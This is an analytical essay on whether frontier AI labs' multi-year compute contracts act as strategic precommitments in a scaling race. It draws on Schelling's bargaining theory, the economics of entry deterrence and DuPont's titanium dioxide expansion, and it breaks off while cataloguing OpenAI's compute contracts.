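# Massive compute commitments as a precommitment to the frontier scaling race

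## What a compute commitment is, and when a promise to spend binds

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the five that probably have the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. Labs use compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity on which AI models run, to train new models and answer customers' requests. Much of the progress in AI so far has come from scaling, which means using more compute.

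A compute commitment is a promise to buy or lease computing capacity over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent their compute from larger companies, have made promises worth hundreds of billions of dollars, often before they had the revenue to pay for them. These promises affect more than the labs' own finances if they work as precommitments, meaning that a lab limits its own later choices and others act differently because they can see that it has. A rival might build less because it concludes that it cannot catch up, or it might hurry to match the commitment. The lab itself, with paid-for capacity to fill, might find it hard to slow down even if it wanted to.

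### Why labs reserve capacity years ahead

Installing chips is quick, but finding a site that can power them is harder. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into service in early 2025 and only weeks by late that year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that a usable site needs a large power connection, finished grid work, permits and equipment, and that different developers control the few sites that have them. Anthropic and its data-centre partner Fluidstack therefore took space at five sites at once.

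Chip orders also stretch over years. The investment firm InterCapital reports that, under an April 2026 agreement, the chip designer Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips between 2027 and 2031. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw.) Labs still have to wait for capacity after signing a contract. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguished the capacity a lab has under contract from the capacity that is online, with power and permits.

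A lab therefore has to order compute before it knows how much demand there will be. It risks paying for idle chips if it orders too much, and turning customers away and training its next model late if it orders too little. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualized revenue, roughly the latest month's revenue scaled up to a year, at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. A plan made in the autumn of 2025 could have been wrong by a factor of five. Anthropic apparently did underestimate demand. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for its coding and office products took the company by surprise and that it scrambled for capacity.

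Price also favors long contracts. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter series based on company filings, compares what buyers pay per megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt) of capacity under contracts of different lengths. Contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million per megawatt per year, while those of five years or more cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At the top of that long-term range, five years cost $93.5 million, which would buy less than two and a half years at the short-term rate. The comparison is rough because buyers differ in credit, chips differ in age, and sellers do not all measure power the same way. The short-term rate could also fall. Even so, a lab that expects to need the capacity for most of five years has an ordinary commercial reason, unrelated to its rivals, to sign a long contract. The size of a commitment is therefore poor evidence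 of a strategic motive.

### From letter of intent to owned data centre

Arrangements called "commitments" differ greatly in what they oblige a lab to do. The table lists the main forms, from least to most binding.

| Form | What the lab owes | Who pays if the lab does not want the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing | Nobody, beyond what each side spent on preparation |
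| "Up to" framework | Any stated minimum; the rest is an option | The supplier, for anything it built above the minimum |
| Cloud contract with termination rights | Payments until the notice period ends, plus any exit fee | The lab during the notice period, then the supplier |
| Take-or-pay contract | A minimum sum, used or not | The lab, once the supplier delivers |
| Long lease | Rent for the full term | The lab; if it defaults, any guarantor and then the lenders |
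| Owned data centre | The construction cost and any debt behind it | The owner |

A letter of intent can look like a binding commitment when it isn't one. In September 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI, under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as each gigawatt was deployed. In December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). The deal stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. On 1 February 2026 chief executive Jensen Huang said the investment was "never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026).

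The next form of commitment is a promise to spend "up to" a given amount, which gives a large figure to announce but obliges nobody to reach it. Suppliers use this form too. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that when Amazon extended its partnership with Anthropic in April 2026, it invested $5 billion immediately and kept an option to invest up to $20 billion more.

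Termination rights can reduce a commitment just as much. Suppose a lab signs for three years at $1 billion a month. The contract totals $36 billion, but if the lab can leave on 90 days' notice, it is committed to only about $3 billion at any time. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google run to 2029, but after an initial period either party can end them on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors therefore groups them with six-month deals. The right to leave may depend on a single clause. Microsoft's standard purchase terms let it cancel with or without cause, but its contract with the data-centre builder IREN excludes that clause.

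A take-or-pay contract moves the risk of weak demand onto the lab. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion under such contracts, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre delays its payments as well as its compute. CoreWeave likewise expects to earn the revenue in its order backlog, which stood at $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, only if it delivers the service.

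With a lease, more parties back the promise to pay. Epoch AI traced how lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy chips for Anthropic. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion, though part of that gap is because they are repaid last. Leases on buildings can have similar backing. At the Lake Mariner site, Fluidstack leases the space for ten years with two options to extend by five, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Google backs the rent if Fluidstack defaults.

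Google and Meta mostly own their compute. Unlike a tenant, an owner can't get out of the commitment by negotiating a release or giving notice, and the outlay is heavy, at around $50 million a megawatt by Huang's estimate. But both companies have other uses for the chips. Google rents capacity to cloud customers, and Meta runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Owning a data centre therefore commits a company to having the chips, but not necessarily to using them for frontier models.

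The ranking in the table therefore has to account for what the lab can recover. A sunk cost is spending that nobody can recover by cancelling, reselling or reusing what they bought. For a lab under contract, it equals the payments the lab cannot avoid minus what the capacity could earn in another use. A lab might reserve a megawatt at $18.7 million a year with the right to resell it. While short-term capacity sells for $40 million, the lab could leave at a profit, so the contract hardly constrains it. If the market price dropped to $10 million, the lab would lose $8.7 million a year by leaving. Contracts that look binding on paper bind most in a slump, and many of them may have bound labs rather little in the tight market of 2026.

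All this makes industry totals hard to interpret. The most complete public count, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), put signed contracts for AI computing at $1.57 trillion in mid-November 2026. That figure counts "up to" ceilings in full. It excludes data-centre leases, which AIStockWire lists separately at $201 billion, because tenants often resell leased space as cloud computing and the same money would be counted twice. About 28% of the total, all of it Anthropic's, is labelled non-cancelable. For another 44%, all of it OpenAI's, no public document gives the cancellation terms. Headline totals that also include letters of intent and construction plans are larger but less meaningful.

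### Precommitment and its tests

The theory of binding oneself comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

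In the book, Schelling defined a strategic move as one that influences another person's choice in the mover's favour by changing what that person expects the mover to do. He illustrated it with a small game in which Column chooses I or II, and Row then chooses i or ii. The cells show each player's payoff.

| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row answers i** | Row 2, Column 5 | Row 1, Column 0 |
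| **Row answers ii** | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 5, Column 2 |

Column expects Row to answer I with i, which gives Column 5, and II with ii, which gives Column 2. So Column picks I, and Row gets 2. If Row publicly attaches a fine of 5 to its own choice of i, that choice leaves Row with −3 or −4, so Row will answer ii whatever Column picks. Column would now get 1 from I and 2 from II, so it picks II, and Row gets 5 without paying the fine. A fine of 1 would be too small to change Column's choice. Row would still answer I with i, so Column would still pick I, and Row would get 1 instead of 2.

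A compute commitment must therefore pass three tests. Rivals must be able to see it. Reversing it must cost the lab more than the lab would gain. And it must be able to change what rivals do, so they must learn of it while they still have a choice. Schelling described two bargainers who negotiate by letter and each post a binding offer before the other's arrives, which leaves both stuck with incompatible positions. Labs that sign large contracts in the same months may be in a similar situation.

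The second test is the hardest for a contract to pass. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could pay the third person a modest sum to call off the bet. For a lab, the third person is the supplier, which may release the lab for little money if other customers are waiting. Schelling's remedy was to bet with many people at once, because bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. The lease financing behind Anthropic's chips comes close to that arrangement, because several classes of lenders and a guarantor all want the payments to continue.

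People who could bind themselves often prefer not to. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) that states in the Cold War mostly kept the option to back out, because being dragged into the wrong war would be so damaging. The 90-day clauses in AI contracts suggest that some labs and suppliers are similarly wary of being locked into the wrong investment.

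### Which way rivals move

A commitment that passes all three tests can still backfire, depending on how competitors respond. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; journal version 1985) distinguishes two cases by how one firm's more aggressive play changes its competitors' marginal profit, the gain a competitor makes from acting slightly more aggressively itself. If that gain falls, competitors ease off, and the firms' moves are strategic substitutes. If it rises, competitors become more aggressive too, and the moves are strategic complements.

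Two bakeries on one street can show both. If one installs a second oven and bakes much more bread, an extra loaf earns the other baker less, so he bakes fewer. If one cuts its prices, the other baker usually gains by cutting his own. But Bulow and colleagues showed that competition over either quantity or price can lead a rival to back off or to match the move, depending on how customers respond. The fact that compute is a quantity therefore doesn't settle which response to expect in AI.

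Earlier studies had stressed that firms build excess capacity to keep others out. Bulow and colleagues showed that under strategic complements, where aggressive investment by one firm prompts its rivals to invest more, a firm does better to invest less than it otherwise would. If compute works that way, a lab that signs an enormous contract to deter its rivals has made a mistake, though it may still have good commercial reasons to sign.

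### Costly signals

A commitment can also influence people by what it reveals about the lab. A costly signal is an action whose consequences would deter someone who did not mean it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader sinks costs by spending now, for instance by mobilizing troops. A leader ties hands by making a public threat or promise, so that voters will punish him if he backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying hands, although this carries a greater risk of war, because money spent on mobilization is gone whatever happens, while a leader who ties his hands is punished only if he backs down. Fearon added that the absence of bluffing in the model is a puzzle, since people sometimes bluff in real cases.

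One action can both sink costs and tie hands, as Slantchev argues about military moves, and compute contracts seem to do both. Prepayments are sunk costs, and IREN's recent customers paid 45% to 55% of the price of the chips up front. Chief executives tie their hands when they tell investors and staff that the company will have the most compute in the industry, since a retreat would be embarrassing. The take-or-pay minimum fits neither category well. The lab owes it whether it scales up or slows down, so slowing down brings no added penalty of the kind an angry electorate would impose. But because the lab has to pay for the reserved chips anyway, they are nearly free to use, which gives it a standing reason to use them.

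*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI. It added two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair: installment costs, which the sender pays in the future, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can offset later. Its examples mostly concern responsible conduct. Public pledges to test models tie hands, and investment in testing facilities sinks costs. Compute spending fits the longer list better than Fearon's, because a take-or-pay minimum is an installment cost and a data centre that the owner can rent out is a reducible cost. Spending is weaker evidence of a lab's resolve the more of the cost the lab expects to recover from customers.

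### Who is watching

Rivals see the announcement of a contract but often not its exit terms, so they have to guess whether it passes the second test. The same contract also serves as a sales pitch to investors. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote to its investors that compute capacity was its advantage over Anthropic. When Anthropic expanded its deal with Amazon a week later, Axios read this as a sign that Anthropic would spend heavily too.

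Suppliers use the promise to borrow and build, so they care most about whether the lab can pay. IREN borrowed at about 7% against its contract with Microsoft and at 9% against deals with less creditworthy customers. The suppliers' shareholders worry about this too. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion figure in circulation. An earlier instalment of Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* noted that CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's 6%, but cautioned that only the sequence of events is established, not that the report caused the falls.

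Recruits are the fourth audience, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the people he was hiring "industry-leading levels of compute". Such a promise could fully persuade recruits without influencing rivals.

For each case that follows, we therefore ask whether the commitment binds the lab, so that slowing down would cost it more than carrying on, and whether it changes what anyone else does.

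## DuPont in titanium dioxide: building capacity to keep rivals small

Capacity preemption means building or reserving capacity early so that rivals build less or stay out. In the late 1970s, economists worked out when it should work in theory. At the time, the American chemical company DuPont was trying something close to it with titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper and plastics. In 1972 DuPont had decided to build nearly all the new capacity that the US market would need until the mid-1980s. Its planning papers later became evidence in a competition case, so researchers can compare what its managers expected rivals to do with what the rivals did.

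### A threat the incumbent would carry out

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm could keep others out by holding more capacity than it needed. If a newcomer arrived, the firm would use the spare capacity and push the price so low that entry would be unprofitable. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979, journal version 1980), Dixit asked what the established firm would want to do after the newcomer entered. Athens University of Economics and Business' *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explains that Spence's firm held idle capacity only because his solution allowed a threat the firm would have no interest in carrying out.

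A numerical example shows why this matters. An incumbent serves a market, and one entrant is deciding whether to join it. The price is P = 120 − Q, where Q is the two firms' total sales, so every extra unit lowers the price by 1. Each unit sold requires a unit of capacity, which costs 30 to build and nothing to run. The entrant must also pay a one-off entry cost, F.

If the incumbent has made no commitment, both firms pay 30 for each unit they sell. A firm whose rival sells q units earns the most by selling (90 − q)/2. Beyond that, another unit brings in less than it costs, because it also lowers the price of the firm's other units. When both firms sell 30 units, neither can earn more by changing its output. The price is then 60, so each firm makes 30 per unit, and the entrant earns 900 before paying F.

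Now suppose the incumbent builds its capacity before the entrant decides and can never get the money back. It has already spent the 30 a unit when the entrant arrives, and using a unit it owns costs nothing more, so its best output rises to (120 − q)/2. The entrant still has to buy capacity, so its formula is unchanged. Both firms are producing their best output when the incumbent sells 50 units and the entrant sells 20. The price is then 50, and the entrant makes 20 on each of its 20 units, or 400. The incumbent will never use more than 50 units against an entrant, however many it owns, because selling more would reduce its revenue.

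Suppose that entry costs 425. If the incumbent has K units of capacity and uses them all, the entrant can earn at most ((90 − K)/2)² before paying that cost, which equals 425 when K is about 48.8. Because 48.8 is less than 50, the entrant knows that the incumbent would use all of its capacity, and stays out. The incumbent then sells 48.8 units at a price of about 71 and earns about 2,011 after paying for the capacity. If it let the entrant in instead, its best choice would be to build 45 units, leaving the entrant to sell 22.5, and it would earn only about 1,013.

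Keeping the entrant out is also cheap. A monopolist with no fear of entry would build 45 units of capacity and earn 2,025, so the extra 3.8 units reduce the incumbent's profit by 14. If entry cost more than about 506, the incumbent wouldn't need the extra units, because 45 would be enough to deter the entrant.

With an entry cost of 300, the incumbent would need about 55 units to keep the entrant out, but it would use only 50 of them after entry. Knowing this, the entrant expects to earn 400, so it pays the 300 and comes in. An incumbent that had built the 55 units anyway would earn about 839, less than if it had built 45 and shared the market. In general, the cheaper entry is, the further an incumbent has to depart from the investment it would otherwise make, and the more attractive it becomes to let the entrant in (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2022).

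Spence's reasoning would give a different answer, because his entrant expects the incumbent to use everything it has built. If entry cost only 100, an incumbent following Spence would build 70 units, sell 60 while it had the market to itself, and keep 10 idle to deter entry. In Dixit's version, the incumbent gains nothing from the idle 10. Deterrence works through capacity the firm uses, so an outsider who looks for idle factories may miss it.

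### How resale value weakens the threat

All of this depends on the incumbent being unable to recover the cost of its capacity. Suppose it could sell capacity after entry for 80% of the cost, or 24 a unit. Using a unit would then mean giving up 24, so the incumbent's best output after entry would fall to (96 − q)/2. The incumbent would produce 34 units and the entrant 28, at a price of 58. The entrant would earn 28 × 28 = 784 before entry costs, so it would enter even if entry cost 425. An incumbent that had built 48.8 units to keep it out would sell about 15 of them.

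| Situation after entry | Incumbent sells | Entrant sells | Price | Entrant's earnings before F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 30 | 30 | 60 | 900 |
| 80% of capacity cost recoverable | 34 | 28 | 58 | 784 |
| Incumbent leads and shares the market | 45 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 506 |
| Nothing recoverable, 50 units or more built | 50 | 20 | 50 | 400 |

Even a much smaller resale value can undo the commitment. If the incumbent can recover a share r of its costs, it can push the entrant's earnings no lower than (20 + 10r)². With an entry cost of 425, the threat fails once r passes about 6%. That threshold is unusually low because 425 is only slightly above 400, the minimum when the incumbent can recover nothing. AI chips that other companies would rent resemble the 80% case.

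Uncertain demand makes deterrence more expensive. Suppose the entrant must pay its 425 before anyone knows whether the market will be weak (P = 110 − Q) or strong (P = 130 − Q), with even odds, but can choose its output afterwards. Because it can sell more in a strong market and less in a weak one, it gains more from strong demand than it loses from weak demand. The incumbent now needs about 52 units of capacity to keep it out. If the entrant came in anyway and the market was weak, the incumbent would leave some of that capacity idle.

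The example also assumes that capacity is a strategic substitute, meaning that the entrant wants less of it when the incumbent has more. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a set of University of Ferrara lecture slides on Dixit's paper, adds that the model ignores delays and that the firms play it only once. Real firms need time to build capacity. Allen, Deneckere, Faith and Kovenock studied a version in which an incumbent and an entrant commit to capacity in turn, cannot adjust it immediately after entry, and then compete on price. Whether deterrence works in that version depends partly on capacity and the initial set-up cost.

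### DuPont's cost advantage

The main source on DuPont's plan is FTC (1980), the US Federal Trade Commission's decision in its antitrust case against the company. After the Second World War, DuPont began trying to make titanium dioxide pigment from ilmenite, a cheap and plentiful low-grade ore, using chlorine. Its first such plant, at Edge Moor, Delaware, was ready for trials in 1948 but did not work properly until about 1951. A larger plant followed in 1958 at New Johnsonville, Tennessee. Competitors used either an older sulfuric acid process, which produced about three and a half tons of waste per ton of pigment, or a chlorine process that needed rutile, a purer ore.

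For years DuPont gained little from its effort. Prospectors found large deposits of rutile in Australia, and in the 1960s DuPont itself built a rutile plant at Antioch, California. Then rutile ran short, and its price rose by about 70% between 1965 and 1972. At about the same time, new pollution rules made the acid process expensive. DuPont could now make a pound of pigment for about 16 cents, while its competitors spent about 21 cents.

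Those competitors were mostly small. University of Ferrara's *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, another set of slides, lists National Lead with 23% of the market, American Cyanamid with 14% and four others with 10% or less. It puts the price elasticity of demand in the 1970s at −0.3, meaning that a 10% rise in price reduced sales by only about 3%. In such a market, a modest surplus of pigment can lower the price sharply, because customers need a large discount before they buy much more. A producer considering a new plant therefore had good reason to care how much capacity DuPont was going to add.

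### The plan to take the growth

In May 1972 DuPont's pigments department told the company's executive committee that it expected US demand for titanium dioxide to grow from 713,000 tons in 1971 to between 1 million and 1.1 million in 1980. The department thought DuPont could capture most of that growth, which would raise its market share from a little under a third to 56% by 1980 and perhaps 65% by 1985. The committee agreed in principle. The table uses FTC figures to show how the plan developed over the next four years.

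| DuPont plant | Capacity before the plan (tons a year) | Planned capacity by mid-1976 (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Antioch, California | 28,000 | 30,000 |
| Edge Moor, Delaware | 101,000 | 167,000 |
| New Johnsonville, Tennessee | 141,000 | 252,000 |
| De Lisle, Mississippi (new) | none | 150,000 |
| Total | 270,000 | 599,000 |

DuPont's planned increase of 329,000 tons almost exactly matched the 330,000 tons by which it expected the whole industry's requirements to grow between 1972 and 1980. DuPont had at first planned an even larger increase, including a second production line of 220,000 tons at the new site, but later dropped that line.

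DuPont also used low prices to limit its rivals' expansion. In June 1972 Kerr-McGee, one of the smallest producers, announced an increase, and DuPont did not follow. Its sales director had written that a rise would improve competitors' finances and let them expand. DuPont also held back because its largest customers had guaranteed prices until the end of the year and because it worried about attracting imports. In early 1975 it again refused to follow an increase, and its competitors withdrew theirs. In 1977 they announced an increase of five cents a pound, DuPont raised its price by two, and they lowered theirs to match. A planning group inside DuPont wrote in 1975 that its price forecast should "keep competition in business without enough cash to expand".

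DuPont announced the De Lisle plant in November 1973, before approving any money to build it. Six months later, Kerr-McGee announced plans for a 50,000-ton pigment plant at Mobile, Alabama, and an adjacent facility to upgrade ore. In July 1974, DuPont approved $8 million of an estimated $165 million for De Lisle, to cover partial design and cancellation charges on equipment with long delivery times. It issued a press release about this as well.

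DuPont could still have abandoned the plant at little cost at that point, so the announcement was closer to a letter of intent than to a finished factory. It was believable because DuPont had the lowest costs in the industry and stood to make money from the plant whatever its rivals did.

The recession that began in late 1974 put the plan in doubt. In October 1975 the pigments department, competing with other DuPont projects for limited funds, compared four options: building De Lisle, delaying it, only holding its market share, and not expanding at all. It argued that the market could absorb a large new plant's full output in a little over three years if DuPont built immediately, but would need about five if DuPont waited. If DuPont abandoned De Lisle, the department expected Kerr-McGee to build its plant and several other companies to follow. It predicted that prices would rise at first,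 then fall when all the new capacity opened at once.

The planners also worried that cancelling the new plant would hurt DuPont's reputation. Customers who had been through a shortage were counting on the plant, and competitors had held back because of it. Cancelling, the planners wrote, would give DuPont "an image of having forestalled competitive expansions on a false premise". In Fearon's terms, the announcement had begun to tie DuPont's hands, because its customers could punish it for backing out. The executive committee received the argument about customers in writing, but not the remark about forestalling competitors, and it went ahead with the plant.

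By late 1977, four years after the first announcement, DuPont had spent or committed $140 million of the $182 million authorized, so most of the cost was finally sunk. Demand was still weak, but the department recommended finishing the plant as cheaply as possible and, if necessary, leaving it closed for a while, because delay would save little cash.

### What rivals did

DuPont's competitors did not expand. Kerr-McGee postponed its pigment plant indefinitely in October 1975, and although it built the ore facility, it closed it in 1978. NL Industries, formerly National Lead, asked DuPont for a licence to use the ilmenite process. DuPont refused, and NL announced a 100,000-ton plant but had not begun it by 1979. American Cyanamid and SCM told customers they would like to expand but did nothing. According to the FTC, no producer except DuPont had started a new US plant since 1970.

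DuPont's share of the market rose from about 30% in 1972 to about 42% in 1977. The recession, rather than preemption, explains at least part of this gain. US consumption in 1977 was about the same as in 1972, and for much of that time the industry ran at around 70% of its capacity. A producer with flat sales and spare capacity would have had little reason to build a new plant, whatever DuPont planned. Competitors also had low profits to reinvest. DuPont estimated that in 1972 it earned 29% on its investment in the business before tax and other corporate charges, while the others earned between 3% and 12%. Two of them had closed rutile plants before DuPont adopted its plan.

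The best evidence that De Lisle itself made a difference is DuPont's forecast that Kerr-McGee and others would expand if the plant wasn't built. But the people who wrote it were seeking funding for the plant. In 1976 the department was more cautious. It thought a major expansion would be financially marginal for most competitors, particularly if De Lisle went ahead, and that DuPont's announcements and visible work on the site might sway Kerr-McGee. A year later it calculated that Kerr-McGee would make more from selling its upgraded ore than from turning it into pigment. De Lisle probably influenced some decisions that were already close.

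The plan was much less successful against capacity that already existed. DuPont had expected many of the acid plants to close, but most kept running. Their owners had sunk their costs too, so it paid to operate the plants as long as the price covered running costs and waste disposal. Sinking costs early can discourage rivals from building new plants, but it gives them little reason to close the ones they have. Foreign producers also sold more in the United States when demand was weak elsewhere. DuPont had planned for a share of 51.8% in 1978 and got about 43%.

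### The Federal Trade Commission's case

In April 1978 the Commission accused DuPont of attempting to monopolize the market. Its lawyers, known as complaint counsel, conceded that each of DuPont's actions was lawful by itself. They argued that the expansion, the prices, the announcements and the refusal to license the process together formed an unlawful strategy, which in their words "made no sense unless it results in a monopoly". In a notice accompanying the complaint, the Commission suggested making DuPont sell De Lisle and one of its older plants, and license its technology free of charge.

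An administrative law judge, Miles Brown, dismissed the complaint in August 1979. He thought DuPont had set its prices in response to the market, and that its rivals would have been at much the same disadvantage if DuPont had grown more slowly. The Commission upheld the dismissal on 20 October 1980, but its view of the facts was less favourable to DuPont. It concluded that DuPont had tried to influence prices partly to deprive competitors of money for expansion, and that its managers understood the effects of building such a large plant. It still found the conduct reasonable, because DuPont had based its capacity on sensible forecasts, built a plant no larger than efficiency required, and had not sold below cost or made false announcements.

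The Commission considered Spence's article and set it aside because DuPont had not built excess capacity to hold in reserve. That reason does not rule out Dixit's model, in which the incumbent uses everything it builds. DuPont's costs were about three-quarters of its competitors'. If the incumbent's capacity in the example above cost 23 a unit instead of 30, it would want 48.5 units for its own profit, even with no entrant in mind. It would need 48.8 to keep out an entrant that faces an entry cost of 425. An ordinary investment would therefore provide nearly all of the deterrence. The Commission would have struggled to find a clear sign of preemption because the size of the plant would not show what the firm had intended.

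Economists have also disagreed about the case. Hall (1990) found evidence that idle capacity kept competitors out, whereas Ghemawat (1984), in *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, found no such evidence. Rosenbaum, in *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing*, used market and cost data to show that the strategy was feasible, because the low-cost producer could have expanded enough to hold the price at a level where its rivals would not build. It is still unclear whether DuPont would have built less if it had not cared about its rivals. DuPont did have a smaller plan in early 1972 but replaced it within months. Complaint counsel pointed out, with some support from the Commission, that most of the market changes DuPont gave as reasons for the switch had happened before it adopted the smaller plan.

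### How common preemption is

DuPont may have been unusual. In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, Lieberman (1987) used statistical models to compare when incumbents and newcomers invested, across 38 chemical products. If incumbents were building early to keep others out, they should have invested differently from newcomers, who had no position to protect. In general the two groups behaved alike, and incumbents rarely built excess capacity to deter entry. Gilbert and Lieberman (1987) studied how chemical producers respond to one another's investments, and also did not find that they used idle capacity to deter entry.

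These results are strong evidence against Spence's version of the strategy. They are weaker evidence against Dixit's, since a firm that deters entry with capacity it uses would have no excess capacity. Successful deterrence is also hard to detect, because the deterred entrant never appears in the data.

Cookson (2017), in *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence*, got around this by collecting plans to open new casinos in the United States, including plans that failed. Existing casinos added floor space when it was uncertain whether a casino proposed nearby would open, but not when its entry was assured. This suggests they were trying to deter entry, because a casino that only wanted to prepare for tougher competition would have had at least as much reason to expand when the competitor was sure to come. The average expansion, 2,300 square feet, was associated with a 6.8 percentage point higher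 chance that the plan would fail. Some of that association could arise because shaky plans fail more often anyway, but Cookson concludes that the expansions did deter entry, especially where newcomers faced other serious obstacles.

The difference between casinos and chemical plants fits the theory. A proposed casino threatens particular neighbours, each of which can see the plan and gains a good deal if it fails. Where many incumbents share a market, deterrence is a public good, as *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy* (Das Varma and De Stefano, 2022) points out. Every incumbent benefits when an entrant stays away, including those that spent nothing to discourage it, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others, and together they may invest too little.

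Incumbents respond differently to newcomers than to each other. In a companion article, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, Lieberman (1987) studied how incumbents invested after a new firm entered the market for any of 39 products. In concentrated industries, they invested faster after entry but cut back investment when another incumbent expanded. He found no such difference in less concentrated industries. DuPont's rivals were established producers in a concentrated industry, and their restraint matches this pattern. The large AI labs are also established competitors, so the question for them is usually whether one lab's commitment makes another build less, and only sometimes whether it keeps a new company out.

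### When the strategy works

Taken together, the theory and the evidence suggest that early capacity keeps rivals small under these conditions:

- The firm could recover little of the cost by selling the capacity or putting it to another use.
- It would still want to run the capacity if rivals expanded anyway, because running it is cheap or because its costs are lower than theirs.
- Rivals learn of the commitment, and believe it, before they have sunk money of their own.
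- Expansion is expensive enough for rivals that a moderate fall in their expected earnings changes the decision.
- Demand does not outgrow what the firm has built, or rivals will find room whatever it does.
- The firm keeps enough of the benefit to justify the cost, instead of sharing it with other incumbents that paid nothing.
- Rivals respond to more capacity by building less. In a contest for a prize they may do the opposite.

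## OpenAI: announced capacity far beyond its revenue

DuPont could pay for its pigment plants out of an established business with the lowest costs in the industry. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had far weaker finances when it began signing contracts for computing capacity. In October 2025 it had annual revenue of about $12 billion and could lose about $10 billion that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. Suppliers and investors had to decide how seriously to take promises worth about eighty times the company's annual revenue.

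### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI made most of its deals in the five months from September 2025. They differ greatly in what they oblige it to buy.

| Supplier | Date | Amount and term | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion | Contracts; the total is a ceiling |
| Oracle | Reported September 2025 | About $300 billion over five years | Contract; exit terms not public |
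| Nvidia | September 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts, no end date | Letter of intent |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | Binding for the first gigawatt only |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | Term sheet when announced |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion, no published schedule | Contract; exit terms not public |
| Amazon | November 2025, enlarged in 2026 | $138 billion over eight years | Contract; exit terms not public |
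| Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 megawatts through 2028, reportedly over $10 billion when signed | Contract |

OpenAI's three largest contracts are with cloud companies. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted for another $250 billion of Azure, its cloud service. Oracle, a software company that now also rents out AI chips, confirms that it has a contract with OpenAI, but the $300 billion figure comes from insiders who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, as DIGITIMES reported. Amazon's contract began at $38 billion but has grown to $138 billion and includes two gigawatts of Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. The three contracts total $688 billion, or about 44% of AIStockWire's $1.57 trillion industry total, which is the same share for which no public document gives the cancellation terms.

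The suppliers' accounts offer a partial check. A company's backlog is the revenue it expects under signed contracts, excluding letters of intent. The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent On OpenAI Than The Converse* (2026) calculated that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog at the end of 2025, or about $281 billion. Oracle's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), shows that its backlog rose from $138 billion to $638 billion in a year, mainly because of a few very large cloud contracts. Both companies evidently regard these contracts as enforceable, but a backlog does not show what a customer would have to pay to leave.

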